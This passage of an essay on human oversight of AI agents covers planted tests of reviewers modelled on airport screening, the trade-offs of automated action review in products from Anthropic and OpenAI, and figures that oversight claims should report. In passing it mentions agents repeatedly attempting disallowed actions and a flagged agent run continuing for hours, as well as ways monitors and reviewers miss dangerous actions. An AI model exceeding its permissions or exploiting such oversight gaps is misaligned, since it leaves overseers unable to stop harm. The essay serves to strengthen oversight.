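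Their paper draws its proposals from research on automation and doesn't test them together. In Skitka's experiments, adding a second person didn't reduce errors, which is a reason to test each proposal before relying on it.

### Planted tests

Airports measure their screeners' performance with X-ray machines that occasionally show artificial but realistic threat images during normal work, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. A screener who doesn't respond in time gets a message that she missed a planted threat. She also gets a message when she finds one, or when she raises an alarm and the machine hadn't planted anything.

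An office assistant could do the same by occasionally sending dummy requests, which would let the firm estimate h and give the clerk some practice at saying no. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break or a change of task.

One test a week gives only a rough measure of an individual's performance. Over 46 working weeks, a clerk who really rejects 60% of harmful requests could easily score from 46% to 74%. Twenty such clerks together would produce 920 results, with a margin of error of about three points, so the tests are much better for judging a prompt or a workload than for judging one person. Using them to discipline individuals would also turn a safety measure into workplace surveillance, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

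Tests can also be too easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted images look artificial, which could make them less effective. A dummy request with an odd file name would have the same fault. A clerk might also reject a real attack, assume it was a test and not report it, so the assistant should tell her immediately whether it was a test.

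Planting tests changes the detection rate they are meant to measure. At five requests a day, a weekly test makes about 4% of requests look harmful, compared with 0.5% from real attacks alone. People catch more threats when threats are common, so the clerk's score would probably overstate her performance without the tests. If the firm keeps running the tests, though, it keeps the protection of her higher detection rate.

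### What fewer prompts might cost

A filter can miss something that a person would have caught. In Anthropic's experiment, this happened with only six of the 1,053 commands, so having the user review every command as well would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943, a small gain for more than a thousand decisions. But the danger was evident in the text of those commands. People have a bigger advantage over a filter when the danger depends on something only they know, such as whether a supplier has really changed banks.

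Anthropic's 52 real cases are consistent with this concern, because some came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. The 17% that auto mode allowed may therefore include actions that a person had stopped. The best answer is to send people the decisions that depend on their knowledge, even when the filter doesn't flag them. The clerk could still confirm every change to a supplier's bank details while software reviewed everything else.

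Fewer prompts may also leave people less able to judge the ones that remain. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a user who hasn't seen a prompt for weeks may have to judge an agent that keeps trying things it shouldn't. The old system didn't train judgment well either, because clicking Approve 300 times a day mainly teaches people to approve out of habit. Planted tests and regular work without the agent would probably preserve more skill.

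Automated review also requires people to trust a second system, usually from the company that sold them the first. The two may share weaknesses, and users can't easily tell when an update has made the reviewer worse. OpenAI reports that its reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the actions it checks and that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often. That saves a great deal of attention, but the approval rate doesn't measure how well the reviewer catches dangerous actions. OpenAI tests safety partly with artificial cases because its own staff's sessions contain too few dangerous ones.

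This objection is a stronger reason for outside testing than for a return to constant prompts. An outside laboratory can test an automated reviewer on the same thousand cases after every update, which it could not do with a human clerk.

### What a claim of human oversight should report

A vendor that promises "a human approves every action" has said how often actions are reviewed (r), but not how often reviewers catch attacks (h). The approval rate doesn't measure h either. Suppose that two reviewers each reject 3% of harmless requests, but one rejects every attack and the other rejects none. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, their approval rates are 96.99% and 97.00%.

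Waiting for an accident is also a poor way to find out whether oversight is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who check them, and warns that it can happen long before anything visibly fails. The AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't set a minimum rate at which people must catch harmful actions.

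In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research propose a reporting standard under which companies that use agents in their own AI research would plant flaws in the agents' work and report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American regulators already require similar tests of airport screeners and clinical laboratories, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what AI monitors flag. They caution that planted tests probably overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

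They would also have companies report delays. A high rejection rate does little good if the harm is done before anyone acts. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

The amount of human review a system needs also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. A buyer who saw only the accuracy scores wouldn't know that the first system needed people to review about a third more cases.

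A safety claim that rests on human approval should therefore include at least these figures:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions that reach a person | Shows what the filter misses |
| Share of harmful requests that people reject, at a realistic volume and rarity | Shows what approval adds |
| Share of harmless requests that people reject | Separates good judgement from general suspicion |
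| Requests per person each day, and time spent on each | Shows whether the test matched the real job |
| Time from the action to the review, and from the review to a stop | Shows how much harm can happen first |
| Who took part, what they saw and whether they expected a test | Shows whom the result applies to |

A hypothetical test shows how much work this takes. Over six months, 40 clerks each answer five requests a day, and one request in 200 is a planted attack, for a total of 25,000 requests and 125 attacks. If the clerks reject 75 of the attacks, their measured rejection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 69%. If the filter sends them 80% of harmful actions, the vendor could claim that the filter and clerks together stop between 41% and 55% of those actions overall. Narrowing the margin on the clerks' rate from nine points to five would take about 370 planted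 attacks, so the test would have to run for a year and a half or use three times as many clerks.
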